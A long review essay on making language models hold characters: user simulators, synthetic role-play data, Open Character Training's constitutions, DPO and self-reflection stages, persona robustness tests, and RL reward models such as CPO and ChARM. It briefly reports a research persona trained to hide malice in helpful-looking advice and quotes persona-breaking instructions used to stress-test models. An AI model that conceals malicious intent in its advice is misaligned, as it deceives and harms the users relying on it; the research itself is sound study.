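Assistants have improved greatly since GPT-4o, but not much at passing for real users. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B were little better at this than an untuned model with 8 billion parameters. Gul and colleagues counted a simulated conversation as natural if it fooled at least one of three detectors. GPT-5.6-Sol met this standard in 10.2% of conversations overall, 36% when the user had one request and about 1% when the user had five.

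*LLM Roleplay* (2024) found in user studies that people had difficulty telling its prompted dialogues from real ones. This older result seems to conflict with the findings above, but both can be true because people are easier to fool than trained detectors. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* adds that someone judging single replies can't see a lack of variety. A model could pass every time with the same typical human answer, and a model trained on thousands of those answers would learn to give similar ones.

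*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence on whether the contamination does any harm in training. The researchers used RL to train copies of one small assistant, each in conversation with a different simulated user. One simulated user was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct prompted to act like a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. Then 283 people chatted with the resulting assistants while working on pieces of writing.

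The assistant trained with the prompted role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the original, which is no detectable improvement. The one trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1%. On a separate benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with the plain role-player beat the original 55.4% of the time. Giving the role-player persona descriptions, such as an impatient user, raised this to 61.3%, and using the fine-tuned user instead raised it to 68.4%. A larger role-player brought no significant gain.

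Both simulated users came from the same instruction-tuned model, so the advantage must come from the human messages. The experiment shows that an assistant playing a user is a poor substitute for a person as a training partner. It doesn't test what happens when a model learns directly from the assistant's lines, as in role-play SFT. The closest test is the small CoSER experiment with 200 samples, in which authentic dialogue had no reliable advantage over GPT-4o's version.

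### The Operation Veja pilot

Liu, Kumdam and colleagues (2026), in *Operation Veja*, argue that synthetic character data is inherently limited. They had tried to model Makise Kurisu, a young neuroscientist in the visual novel *Steins;Gate* who is intensely curious but guarded with strangers. In their view, a model asked to write such a character can't balance the two traits, so it makes her either needlessly mean or far too open. Models can't generate data that teaches this conflict if none of them can write it.

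A model can also fail at a cold character by making the character too cold. Excessive meanness is not the assistant's usual manner, so counting this failure as contamination broadens the meaning of the term.

The proposed remedy, VEJA, is a profile of a character's values, experiences, judgments and abilities, and of how each affects the others. For the pilot, 15 people each received a VEJA profile of Kurisu and a ten-day story timeline, and wrote a conversation with her. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the comparison set from the same timeline, with 20 invented users. A smaller Gemini model then judged 100 random pairs with the authorship hidden. It preferred the human-written dialogue 43 times and the synthetic dialogue 28 times, with 29 ties.

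That is weak evidence. Excluding ties, the human writers won 61% of 71 comparisons, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. The pilot also covered just one character and didn't involve training a model.

The comparison also can't separate the benefit of human authorship from that of the framework, because the human writers had the VEJA profile and Gemini didn't. Liu and colleagues admit this confound, but maintain that the framework is what allowed the writers to be so consistent. A simple way to test this would have been to give Gemini the same profile.

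The judge's published comments suggest tone was only part of the problem. It rejected one synthetic dialogue because Kurisu isn't known to speak Chinese. In another, she didn't respond to vulgar sexual remarks with the sharp retort the judge expected, which does look like an assistant's reluctance to answer back.

### What the remedies can fix

**Human rewriting.** Zhou and colleagues had workers rephrase GPT-4's stiff Chinese dialogues in everyday language. This addresses style and costs less than writing dialogues from scratch, but it doesn't change how a character behaves unless the workers also change what happens. A character who politely gives in, for example, will still give in when the wording is casual. Nobody can tell how much the rewriting helped CharacterGLM, because the team mixed these dialogues with three other kinds of data.

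Taking dialogue from novels keeps the assistant's voice out of the lines the model learns to reproduce. Yu and colleagues chose this method partly because they thought GPT-written dialogue lacked human likeness, and their annotators' strong preference for the trained model is the best evidence in its favour. Assistant models still produce much of the material around the dialogue. Profiles written by GPT-4o matter less because the SFT loss doesn't cover them. CoSER's inferred thoughts are a greater risk because they are part of the character's messages.

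The same reasoning applies to UserLM. GPT-4o wrote every summary used in its training, but people wrote every message it learned to produce, and its output sounded human.

*Antislop* (2025) describes a system that lists a model's overused patterns and blocks them as the model writes, backing up and trying again whenever one appears. It suppressed every listed pattern without measurable loss of quality, but with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 phrases it cut writing speed by 69–96%. That slowdown is tolerable when a developer only has to build a dataset once. The project also offers a way to train the suppression into the model's weights.

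Phrase lists can catch clichés such as shivers running down spines, but they miss a villain who apologises in new wording. A developer might therefore ask an LLM judge to remove anything that sounds like an assistant, but results from Gul and colleagues suggest that this would work badly. When they used an LLM judge to reward naturalness during RL, only 14.0% or 24.5% of the resulting conversations passed as natural, depending on how the judge gave its verdict. With no reward for naturalness, 42.0% passed. Using a small detector instead, retrained every 25 steps on fresh real and simulated conversations, raised the figure to 71.8%. A trained detector is therefore the more promising filter, but it needs real dialogue for comparison, which doesn't exist for most fictional characters.

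*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* compares seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and its results support UserLM's gain in style from starting with a base model. The base models' messages very closely matched the distribution of human messages, scoring 0.95–0.97 out of 1 on three collections of online text and chat, while the instruction-tuned models scored much lower. In most pairs, the base model also followed human patterns of asking, answering and confirming more closely.

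The drawback of base models is that their messages often don't fit the conversation. In *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), a Llama 3 base model with no further training matched real users' style more closely than Gemini 2.5 Flash did (similarity scores of 0.265 and 0.177), but only 28.5% of its messages were valid in context, compared with 83.2% of Gemini's. Fine-tuning reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. For the programming and mathematics tasks, Naous and colleagues had to stop UserLM-8b from opening messages with "I", "You" or "Here", and to discard messages that were too long or repeated earlier ones. In a later test by Gul and colleagues, half of UserLM-8b's conversations passed as natural, but only 13.0% also stayed coherent, covered most of the request and ended properly.

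The same team's successor model, UserLM-2.0, reached 46.2% despite starting from an instruction-tuned Llama. The team fine-tuned it on real users' messages, then used RL to reward both naturalness and staying on task. Starting from a base model therefore isn't essential, at least when a developer has nearly 168,000 human conversations for the first stage. But UserLM-2.0 still shows traces of its origins. A detector trained specifically to recognise its messages gave them an average 9.4% chance of being real, compared with 96.4% for messages from real users.

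Tandem modelling is meant to combine the benefits of base and instruction-tuned models. A base model writes several possible replies, and an instruction-tuned model picks the one that best fits the conversation, without editing it. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* reports that this preserved nearly all of the base model's variety and came closer to human conversational patterns than either kind of model alone. The method looks well suited to writing character data, but the selecting model could reintroduce the assistant's voice by always choosing the most agreeable reply. The experiments covered ordinary conversation and customer tasks, where that bias would be hard to see.

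Whether to start from a base model or an instruction-tuned one is less clear for role-play than for simulated users. A role-play model has to follow a detailed profile of a new character each time, and instruction tuning helps with that. CoSER and Beyond Dialogue both used instruction-tuned models, and neither project published a matching version trained from a base model.

### The reply in favour of synthetic data

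Defenders of synthetic data can point to its range as well as its low price. A model can write a hundred scenes for a newly invented character, while novels contain only the characters and situations their authors chose.

There is also evidence that synthetic data works. In *PLACES* (2023), people rated chatbots trained on synthetic conversations about as highly as those trained on human conversations, and found the synthetically trained chatbots the most natural and least repetitive. The model that generated the conversations was given handwritten examples of good conversation. But the study concerned friendly small talk, where an agreeable manner does little harm.

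The claim of a fixed ceiling also looks too strong. PersonaArena improved a model by training it on the best 50 scenes from a larger collection, which shows that a developer can train on a generator's best output instead of its average. This requires a judge that can recognise the best output, and LLM judges are unreliable on the qualities at issue.

Careful instructions to the generator also help. *Real or Robotic?* found that the wording of the prompt often affected the quality of a simulation more than the choice of model did. But in the UserLM study, the detector still recognised nearly all of the assistants, even though they were clearly told to be brief and imperfect. Instructions seem to work better for giving a model particular traits than for making it pass as a person. *Open Character Training* (2025) instilled distinct personalities using transcripts that models generated from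 written character descriptions. Those characters were still assistants, though, so traces of the assistant's voice mattered much less than they would in Marta.

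## The view that the assistant's default personality should be rewritten

Better examples can teach a model to play Marta well, but it still reverts to the polite assistant if a customer pleads for long enough or a software fault removes the persona prompt. Some researchers therefore want to change the default personality itself. If the default were already curt, the model would remain curt when it stopped playing Marta.

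*Open Character Training* compares this to the difference between an actor's behavior onstage and offstage. Its hypothesis is that traits learned deeply enough will replace the model's expectations about how an assistant behaves when it isn't playing anyone. That would address both suspected causes of drift, the prompt's fading influence and the pull of helpfulness training.

Research on models' internals gives this view some support. For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers had three models play 275 roles and averaged the models' internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it writes) for each role. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the assistant. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, with the default assistant almost at that extreme, and bards and ghosts were at the other. In Llama 3.3 70B, the traits least like the default included sarcastic, petty and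 irreverent, so a disagreeable character's activations are far from the model's usual ones.

The same pattern appeared in a base model, so assistant training seems to select one position in a range of characters the model already has. The study concludes that this training ties models to that position only loosely, which should make the default personality easier to change. However, a new default could drift just as easily.

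AI companies already shape their assistants' personalities in this way. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024), Claude 3 was the company's first model to receive character training. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, including one about not just telling people what they want to hear. Claude then wrote user messages relevant to each trait, wrote several replies to them with the traits in view, and ranked the replies by how well they fit the traits. Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model, which scores replies. No human rated the replies, though researchers checked how each trait changed Claude's behavior. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced an earlier list of principles with a constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses this document to write training conversations and rank possible replies. *Claude's new constitution*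 (Willison, 2026) puts the document's length at over 35,000 tokens.

Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the technique as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026. The main exception, *Open Character Training*, which Lambert wrote with Sharan Maiya, Henning Bartsch and Evan Hubinger, comes with public code and data.

### Writing a constitution for a character

Maiya and colleagues start with a constitution of about ten handwritten statements in which the assistant describes itself. The one for a humorous assistant includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Anthropic's 2023 constitution consisted mostly of instructions for choosing between two replies, whereas first-person statements can go straight into a prompt to describe the character the model should play.

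The team wrote constitutions for 11 personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, flourishing, loving and misaligned. The remorseful persona apologises constantly and doubts its own abilities. The flourishing persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. The misaligned persona hides malice in advice that looks helpful. The team trained each persona into three small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

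Writing a constitution takes trial and error, and the team revised its wording after testing early models. Lambert explains why this is necessary by contrasting a constitution with OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that states how the finished model should behave. A constitution is used in training, so its effect only becomes clear afterward, and some constitutions don't produce a usable model at all.

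It isn't clear how much explanation a constitution should include. Anthropic argues that a model needs to understand the reasons for a principle to apply it well in new situations, but its announcement includes no experiment comparing the new document with the old list. Ten plain statements were enough to produce recognisable personalities in small models.

### Training against the assistant's own replies

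The next stage uses DPO to transfer the character from a stronger teacher model to the student. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, is given a system prompt containing the constitution and an instruction to express the traits it describes without mentioning them. The student answers the same user messages with no special instructions. Each training pair uses the teacher's reply as the preferred response and the student's as the rejected one.

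The training data leave out the teacher's system prompt, so the student learns to answer messages in character without it. The messages come from LIMA, a small general-purpose dataset, and from a new set designed to bring out each statement in the constitution.

When asked what it most liked to talk about with humans, the original Llama listed eight topics and offered to help. DPO makes this sort of reply less likely. After DPO, the sarcastic version made fun of people who still find their cat cute when it wakes them at 4 a.m.

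DPO compares the model with a frozen copy from before training. For each reply, let

r = log(p_new / p_old)

where p_new is the probability that the model now gives the whole reply and p_old is the probability that the frozen copy gives it. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β × (r_chosen − r_rejected)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training lowers this loss by widening the gap between the two values of r. The constant β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how much a given gap affects the loss.

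Suppose the preferred reply has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected reply has a log-ratio of −3, which makes it about a twentieth as likely. The gap is 5, and multiplying by β gives 0.5. σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and −log 0.62 is about 0.47. These changes apply to whole replies, so the effect on each token is small. Over a reply of 100 tokens, a log-ratio of +2 raises the probability of each token by an average of about 2%.

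| r for the preferred reply | r for the rejected reply | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.47 |
| 0 | −5 | 0.47 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.47 |
| +10 | −10 | 0.13 |

The first row is the start of training, when the model and its frozen copy are identical. The three middle rows have the same loss, although in the fourth row the in-character reply has become less likely than it was before training. DPO can therefore lower its loss just by making the ordinary assistant's reply much less likely. The team added a small SFT term, which works against this by rewarding the preferred replies directly, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

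With this loss, a lapse such as Marta's "No problem, I'll rush it!" could serve as the rejected reply. But the teacher is an assistant too, so DPO removes only the assistant habits that the teacher dropped while in character. If both replies in a pair end with an offer of further help, the comparison does little to train the student out of making one. Even when fully trained, Llama still mentioned in a sarcastic reply about vaccines that it was just a language model.

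### Having the model describe itself

In the last stage, the student generates its own training data. It answers each of ten prompts about its character 1,000 times, producing 10,000 self-reflections. The prompts include requests for a Wikipedia-style biography and a letter to an earlier version of itself. Two copies of the student also hold 2,000 ten-turn conversations, half with no set topic and half with an invitation to reflect on themselves. The team then trains the student on all 12,000 texts with supervised fine-tuning.

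The reflections and self-conversations are meant to fill in details that a short constitution leaves out. In its biography, the nonchalant Llama claimed that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The self-conversations were much more varied than the reflections. In one, two sarcastic copies discussed in great detail what it is like to watch paint dry. The conversation length was a compromise, since shorter exchanges were unimaginative and longer ones tended to become too esoteric to follow.

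The team's name for this stage, "introspection", is generous, because the student has the constitution in its system prompt when it writes these texts and is partly restating it. The team removes that prompt before training on the reflections, which makes the stage a second round of moving the constitution from the prompt into the weights.

This detail may explain an apparent conflict with *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), which found that repeated SFT on synthetic data rarely strengthened traits and that they mostly stayed level or faded. Those experiments mainly used open-ended prompts that barely hinted at the trait, whereas the student in *Open Character Training* is given a list of its traits. In the same experiments, repeated DPO could strengthen traits unless each round restarted from the original model.

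### How firmly the new personality holds

Maiya and colleagues tested which traits a model prefers by observing its behavior, because models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to how they behave. They gave the model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered a real user's message, and an LLM judge decided which trait the answer showed. The team repeated this 25,000 times with about 150 traits and converted the results to Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a trait 400 points above another should be chosen over it ten times out of eleven.

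Training strengthened the models' preferences both for and against particular traits. The loving and flourishing personas became less arrogant, while the misaligned persona became more argumentative and less remorseful. The constitutions list only desired traits, so the models learned which opposite traits to avoid without an explicit list.

The three models also became more alike. The average correlation between their rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The new personality evidently depended more on the training than on the model it started from. But all three students had copied the same teacher, GLM, so some of the agreement may come from how GLM portrays a loving assistant and not from the constitution itself.

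In a second test, the team tried to make the models drop their personas by adding one of eight instructions to 500 user messages, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had written each reply. Models given a persona through a system prompt often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, preserved the personas well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The fine-tuned models did best on average, and the full method did better than the DPO stage alone.

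However, the instructions don't all test the same thing. If a model stays sarcastic when told to answer in the way that feels most like itself, that is good evidence that sarcasm has become its default. But another instruction asks for a neutral tone, and a model that stays sarcastic then has ignored the user. Both count as successes in the average score. Anthropic explicitly doesn't want Claude to treat its traits as rules it never deviates from, so by that standard a very high score on this test could be a fault.

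The third test is closer to accommodation drift. The original model answered a message in its normal assistant voice, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. It had to return to its character with an out-of-character reply already in the conversation. Finished scenes from novels don't give a model practice at this. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect and random guessing among 11 personas would score about 0.09. It also shows how often an LLM judge found the full method's replies more coherent than each alternative's.

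| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up in character, DPO stage only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Follow-up in character, full method (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than DPO stage only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The self-written data clearly helped the models recover, but it is less clear that self-description was the reason, because the full method also added about 8 million training tokens to the 6 million used for DPO. A fair comparison would use the same number of extra tokens for ordinary in-character conversations. The test also covers only one follow-up turn, in which the user applies no pressure.

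The classifier probably makes the characters look more secure than they are. It has no category for an ordinary assistant and only separates sarcastic replies from poetic or loving ones, so a reply with a faint trace of sarcasm can count as fully in character. The team also trained it on normal replies from the same methods it was used to evaluate, so it may have learned quirks of those methods along with the personas.

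Fine-tuning's advantage over steering in coherence is easy to believe. When steered to be sarcastic, Llama answered a question about vaccines with a long run of hyphenated capitals, and the team had to find a workable steering strength by hand for each model, from 0.7 for Llama to 525 for Gemma. The advantage over prompting is less certain. For Gemma, the result was only about one standard error above an even split. The team's impression was that Gemma exaggerated less than the other models when prompted, and a model that already acts well from a prompt has less to gain from training.

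The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the model that wrote the preferred replies for DPO. It may have favored students that had learned to write like it, which would inflate their scores against prompting and steering. The comparison with the DPO stage alone is less affected by this bias, since both versions had learned from GLM. The team acknowledges that its automated judges could introduce bias and circularity, and recommends checking the results with human raters and other judges.

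### A larger model under challenge

All three students had fewer than 10 billion parameters, small even by 2025 standards. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied the method to Llama 3.3 70B as well as Qwen3-8B. They gave the models 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Victorian spiritualist. For comparison, they trained the same models with SFT on 300 in-character answers per persona.

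The main test measured whether a character would back down. The character first stated a belief that was common in its time but is now known to be false, such as that a luminous ether carries light. The user then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." An LLM judge recorded whether the character stood by the claim. In a separate test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the character would reason from it.

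| Result | Llama 70B, SFT | Llama 70B, full method | Qwen 8B, SFT | Qwen 8B, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defends the claim | 14.2% | 62.3% | 17.3% | 41.6% |
| Reasons from the claim | 34.5% | 70.1% | 26.4% | 53.8% |

This is the best evidence that character training makes a character more resistant to pressure. The SFT models imitated the manner of a Victorian scientist very well but kept the assistant's tendency to back down. On Llama, they identified themselves as the right person 98% of the time, but they often withdrew a claim while still speaking in character.

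On Llama, the models trained with the full method defended only 13.5% of false claims that the historical figure would have rejected, so they weren't simply refusing to concede anything. The SFT models defended just 0.5%, though, which means the full method probably also added some general stubbornness.

More SFT data doesn't seem to close the gap. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained models on as many as 7,049 answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, the models defended her false beliefs no more than 10% of the time. But this test used only one persona and gentler training settings, and the full method also had a different teacher, so the comparison doesn't show which factor made the difference.

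The team also checked for internal changes with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. On a scale from 0 for typical false statements to 1 for typical true ones, the full method raised the score of the characters' false beliefs by 0.12 in Llama, compared with 0.05 for SFT. This shift is small compared with the change in behavior, so a model can apparently learn to keep defending a character's beliefs when challenged without treating them as fact.

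These results apply only partly to the claim about defaults, because the persona prompt stayed in place throughout. They show that the training makes the model hold a prompted character more firmly, but not that it would still play Darwin without the prompt.

*Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* reports an early result from GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model, which began to explain its own motives after character training. That may be welcome in an assistant meant to be trustworthy, but it would be a poor habit for someone like Marta, who wouldn't explain herself to a customer.

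### How far a new default helps role-play

Maiya and colleagues say their method changes the manner of a reply more than its content, and their models mostly kept their scores on standard benchmarks, except with the misaligned persona. This suits a company that wants a livelier assistant, but it gives Marta only half of what she needs, because a sarcastic assistant can still do whatever the customer asks. None of the 11 constitutions describes someone cold or stubborn, and all of them describe an AI assistant rather than a human shopkeeper.

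Changing the default also gives a model only one personality, but a game may need forty. The team trained a separate set of LoRA weights for each combination of model and persona, and a game could swap these as characters enter and leave. But each new character would need its own constitution and roughly 14 million tokens of training data. That is reasonable for a companion app built around one character, but impractical for a website where users invent characters and want to talk to them immediately.

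Changing the default personality also affects users who never asked for a change. Lambert recounts that when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within about a day. Anthropic considers it an open question whether models should have a single coherent character or be easier to customise.

Some researchers think that fine-tuning comes too late to give a model a firm character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) instead shapes character during pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. Its constitution has 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and relationships. Every model then received the same fine-tuning, so that any difference between them would come from pretraining. This approach could establish a personality more firmly, but only developers who train models from scratch could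 use it. Changing the character would also mean repeating pretraining, the most expensive part of the process.

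## The view that models must be rewarded for staying in character

One new default personality is of little use to a model that has to play many characters. Some researchers doubt that examples alone can teach a model to stay in whatever role it is given, so they would use RL to reward it for doing so. SFT shows the model only Marta's good lines, whereas under RL it can write an out-of-character line such as "No problem, I'll rush it!", receive a low score, and become less likely to write it again.

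Ye, Wang and colleagues (*CPO*, 2025) argue that SFT ties a model to the dialogue patterns in its training data and often leaves it dull to talk to. They also point out that RL has worked best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, while role-play has no set of correct answers to check against.

A cautious developer can limit rewards to what a program can check. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from a games laboratory at the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes models fine-tuned on dialogues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters. After SFT, their replies tended to grow longer as a conversation went on, sometimes broke the formatting rules, and occasionally repeated earlier lines word for word. The team then used RL with a reward of 1 for replies that marked actions correctly, contained between 1 and 100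 written characters of speech, and avoided sentences too similar to the character's earlier ones. All other replies received 0.

A given reply always passes or always fails each of these tests. But none of them measures personality, so "No problem, I'll rush it!" would earn full marks.

### Why character is hard to score

Marta could reply well with "No. Tuesday.", "Not by Friday." or a silent nod at the calendar. No single reply is correct, so a scorer has to judge how good each one is. People are too slow to do this for every reply during training, so developers use an LLM judge or a reward model, which is a network trained to give each reply a numerical score.

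Judges often give inconsistent verdicts. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had judges assess the same material three times. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks, the most reliable judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found more consistency. With some randomness in the output, repeated verdicts from one judge matched 86% of the time, while verdicts from different judges matched 76%. Both studies tested general tasks, and role-play is probably harder to judge.

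Removing the randomness from a judge's scores wouldn't solve the problem, because a judge can repeat its scores exactly and still disagree with people (*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, 2026).

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measured that disagreement in role-play. Trained annotators compared pairs of dialogues that were identical except for the character's last message and chose the better message. A scorer was right if it gave that message the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time. The best general-purpose reward model was right 70.6% of the time, GPT-4o 69.1% and GPT-5 67.6%. GPT-5 did no better than the older GPT-4o, so progress in general ability may not fix this by itself.

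### How a small error changes what the model learns

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the RL method that KuaiRP used and that several other role-play projects have tried to improve. The model writes a group of replies to the same message, and a scorer gives each one a reward r. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of every token in a reply with a positive advantage and lowers it for a reply with a negative one. Two mechanisms keep the changes small. In the set-up used by Ye and colleagues, training stops raising a token's probability once the token is 28% more likely than when the model wrote the reply, and stops lowering it once the token is 20% less likely. A separate penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference copy.

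Suppose the model writes four replies for Marta and a judge scores them 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.07. The judge then scores the same replies again, and each score moves by 0.1:

| Reply | First score | Advantage | Second score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. Tuesday. | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| Not Friday. | 0.7 | −1.41 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sadly not, but Tuesday, I promise! | 0.9 | +1.41 | 0.8 | 0 |
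| Tuesday. Mind the door. | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | −1.41 |

The model learns to promise and apologise after the first scoring, and to be curt after the second. Ye and colleagues describe variations in score of this size, in which a reply that scores 0.8 on one occasion gets 0.7 or 0.9 on another.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because when replies are similar, GRPO gives trivial differences the same weight as large ones. Scores of 0.80, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.80 would produce the same advantages as the first column, although the replies are almost tied. A wrong score for one reply also changes the advantages of the others. If only the score for "No. Tuesday." rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the advantage of "Tuesday. Mind the door." falls from 0 to −0.30.

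Ye and colleagues call the general problem reward ambiguity, which includes both unstable scores and vague criteria that give two quite different replies the same mark. Random errors should partly cancel out over thousands of groups, though they would slow learning. A consistent preference for warmth would instead steadily make Marta more like the assistant.

GRPO also gives every token in a reply the same advantage, regardless of how much each contributed to the reward. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a generic phrase that raises the judge's score gets the same reinforcement as one that only this character would use.

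### Comparing replies with each other

Ye and colleagues' Comparative Policy Optimization (CPO) keeps GRPO's arithmetic but has the judge compare responses rather than score each in isolation. People, too, find it easier to say which of two performances is better than to give either one a mark out of ten.

The team first fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 13,230 role-play dialogues and roughly 50,000 pieces of story writing. Training then went as follows:

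1. The model receives a character profile and talks to a simulated user, played by ByteDance's Doubao-Pro-Character.
2. At each point, the model writes 16 possible replies.
3. Qwen2.5-72B reads all 16 together with the profile and the conversation so far. It analyses each reply, ranks them, and gives each a score from 0 to 1 that reflects its place in the group.
4. A length penalty reduces the scores of long replies.
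5. The final scores go into the same advantage formula as in GRPO.

If the judge is strict with one group, all 16 scores should fall together, and subtracting the mean removes the effect. With separate scoring, the judge might be strict with the third reply and generous with the fourth. Comparison still leaves some noise, since a second reading could produce a different ranking. *The Coin Flip Judge?* also found that judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so comparison may introduce bias.

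The length penalty starts above 68 tokens. A reply of 100 tokens loses 0.25, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.55, and a reply of more than 128 tokens scores zero. Without the penalty, average length reached the 128-token limit within a few training steps, because the judge gave long replies higher scores even though its instructions told it to punish them severely.

To check whether comparison helped, Ye and colleagues had people and three LLM judges score five replies in each of 50 conversations. Judging the replies as a group raised the correlation with human scores by 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for GPT-4o and 15% for Qwen2.5-72B. CPO used Qwen2.5-72B, the judge with the smallest gain, for training.

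The effect on the trained models was smaller still. The table shows average scores out of 5 on two Chinese role-play benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | After SFT | GRPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.36 |
| CharacterEval | Qwen2.5-14B | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| CharacterEval | Llama 3 8B | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.20 |
| CharacterBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.33 | 3.41 | 3.49 |
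| CharacterBench | Qwen2.5-14B | 3.57 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
| CharacterBench | Llama 3 8B | 3.29 | 3.31 | 3.36 |

CPO beat GRPO every time, by 0.01 to 0.08 points. That consistency is some evidence that comparison gives a better signal. But on CharacterEval, two of the three models scored the same after CPO as after SFT. For those models, CPO's advantage came mainly from avoiding the slight drop in score that GRPO caused.

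The accuracy of the scorers also limits what such small differences can prove. CharacterEval scores come from a reward model called CharacterRM, which agreed with human preferences only 61.1% of the time in the test by Ding and colleagues, and 56.3% of the time on pairs that tested consistency with the role.

Ye and colleagues built a third test, CharacterArena, in which two models each hold a 15-turn conversation as the same character and DeepSeek-R1 picks the better one. CPO won more often than both SFT and GRPO. Judging whole conversations improves on judging single replies, but the test reused the character profiles from RL training, so it doesn't show how well CPO handles a new character. DeepSeek-R1 matched the human verdict in 73.9% of cases where all five annotators agreed, and less often where they were divided.

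Three graduate students then compared conversations from the Qwen2.5-7B models, with 50 scenarios for each pair of methods. They also preferred CPO to SFT and GRPO, but by smaller margins than in DeepSeek-R1's judgments. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.473, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is the best evidence that people can notice CPO's gains, though it comes from one small model.

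### Whether it takes reinforcement learning

DPO outperformed CPO on both CharacterEval and CharacterBench. Ye and colleagues formed the DPO pairs from the best and worst replies in each group, as ranked by the comparing judge. On CharacterEval, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.47 with DPO and 3.36 with CPO, while Llama 3 8B scored 3.49 and 3.20.

The team suspects that length explains part of this, because the DPO models' replies averaged the full 128 tokens and automated scorers tend to favour long answers. If so, the scores partly reflect length rather than good acting, and CPO's small gains are also harder to interpret. If length isn't the explanation, a simpler method beat RL. A reward that separates good replies from bad may matter more than the algorithm that uses it.

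CPO also rewards one reply at a time, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. It can discourage Marta from softening in her next line, but it can't directly reward her for staying curt through a long conversation.

### ChARM, a reward model for role-play

Instead of asking a general judge to compare replies, a developer can train a specialist. ChARM, a role-play reward model first described in 2025, takes this approach. An ordinary reward model learns from pairs of replies ranked by people, using the loss

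L = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

where r is the score it gives each reply and σ is the same function as in DPO. The loss treats all pairs alike. In one pair, the worse reply may have Marta forget she is a clockmaker, while in another the two replies differ by a single adjective and the annotator nearly tossed a coin.

A margin lets the loss reflect how strong the preference is. In the usual form, the developer subtracts a number m inside the brackets:

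L = −log σ(r_better − r_worse − m)

If the scores differ by 1 and the margin m is 0, the loss is 0.31 and there is little left to learn. If m is 1, the loss is 0.69, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The margin should therefore be large for clear preferences and small for near ties.

ChARM sets an act-adaptive margin for each preference pair using knowledge already in the reward model's weights, because asking people to rate the strength of every preference would be expensive and unreliable. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.5 with its own margins, compared with 88.2 with margins from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and 87.4 with no margin.

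ChARM also learns from unranked pairs. The reward model trains on a small labelled set, labels further pairs itself, and trains again on the enlarged set. With 2,250 human-ranked pairs to start, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 62.1% over four rounds. With 4,800, it peaked at 63.1% after two rounds and then fell back to its starting level, probably because the model was training on its own labelling errors.

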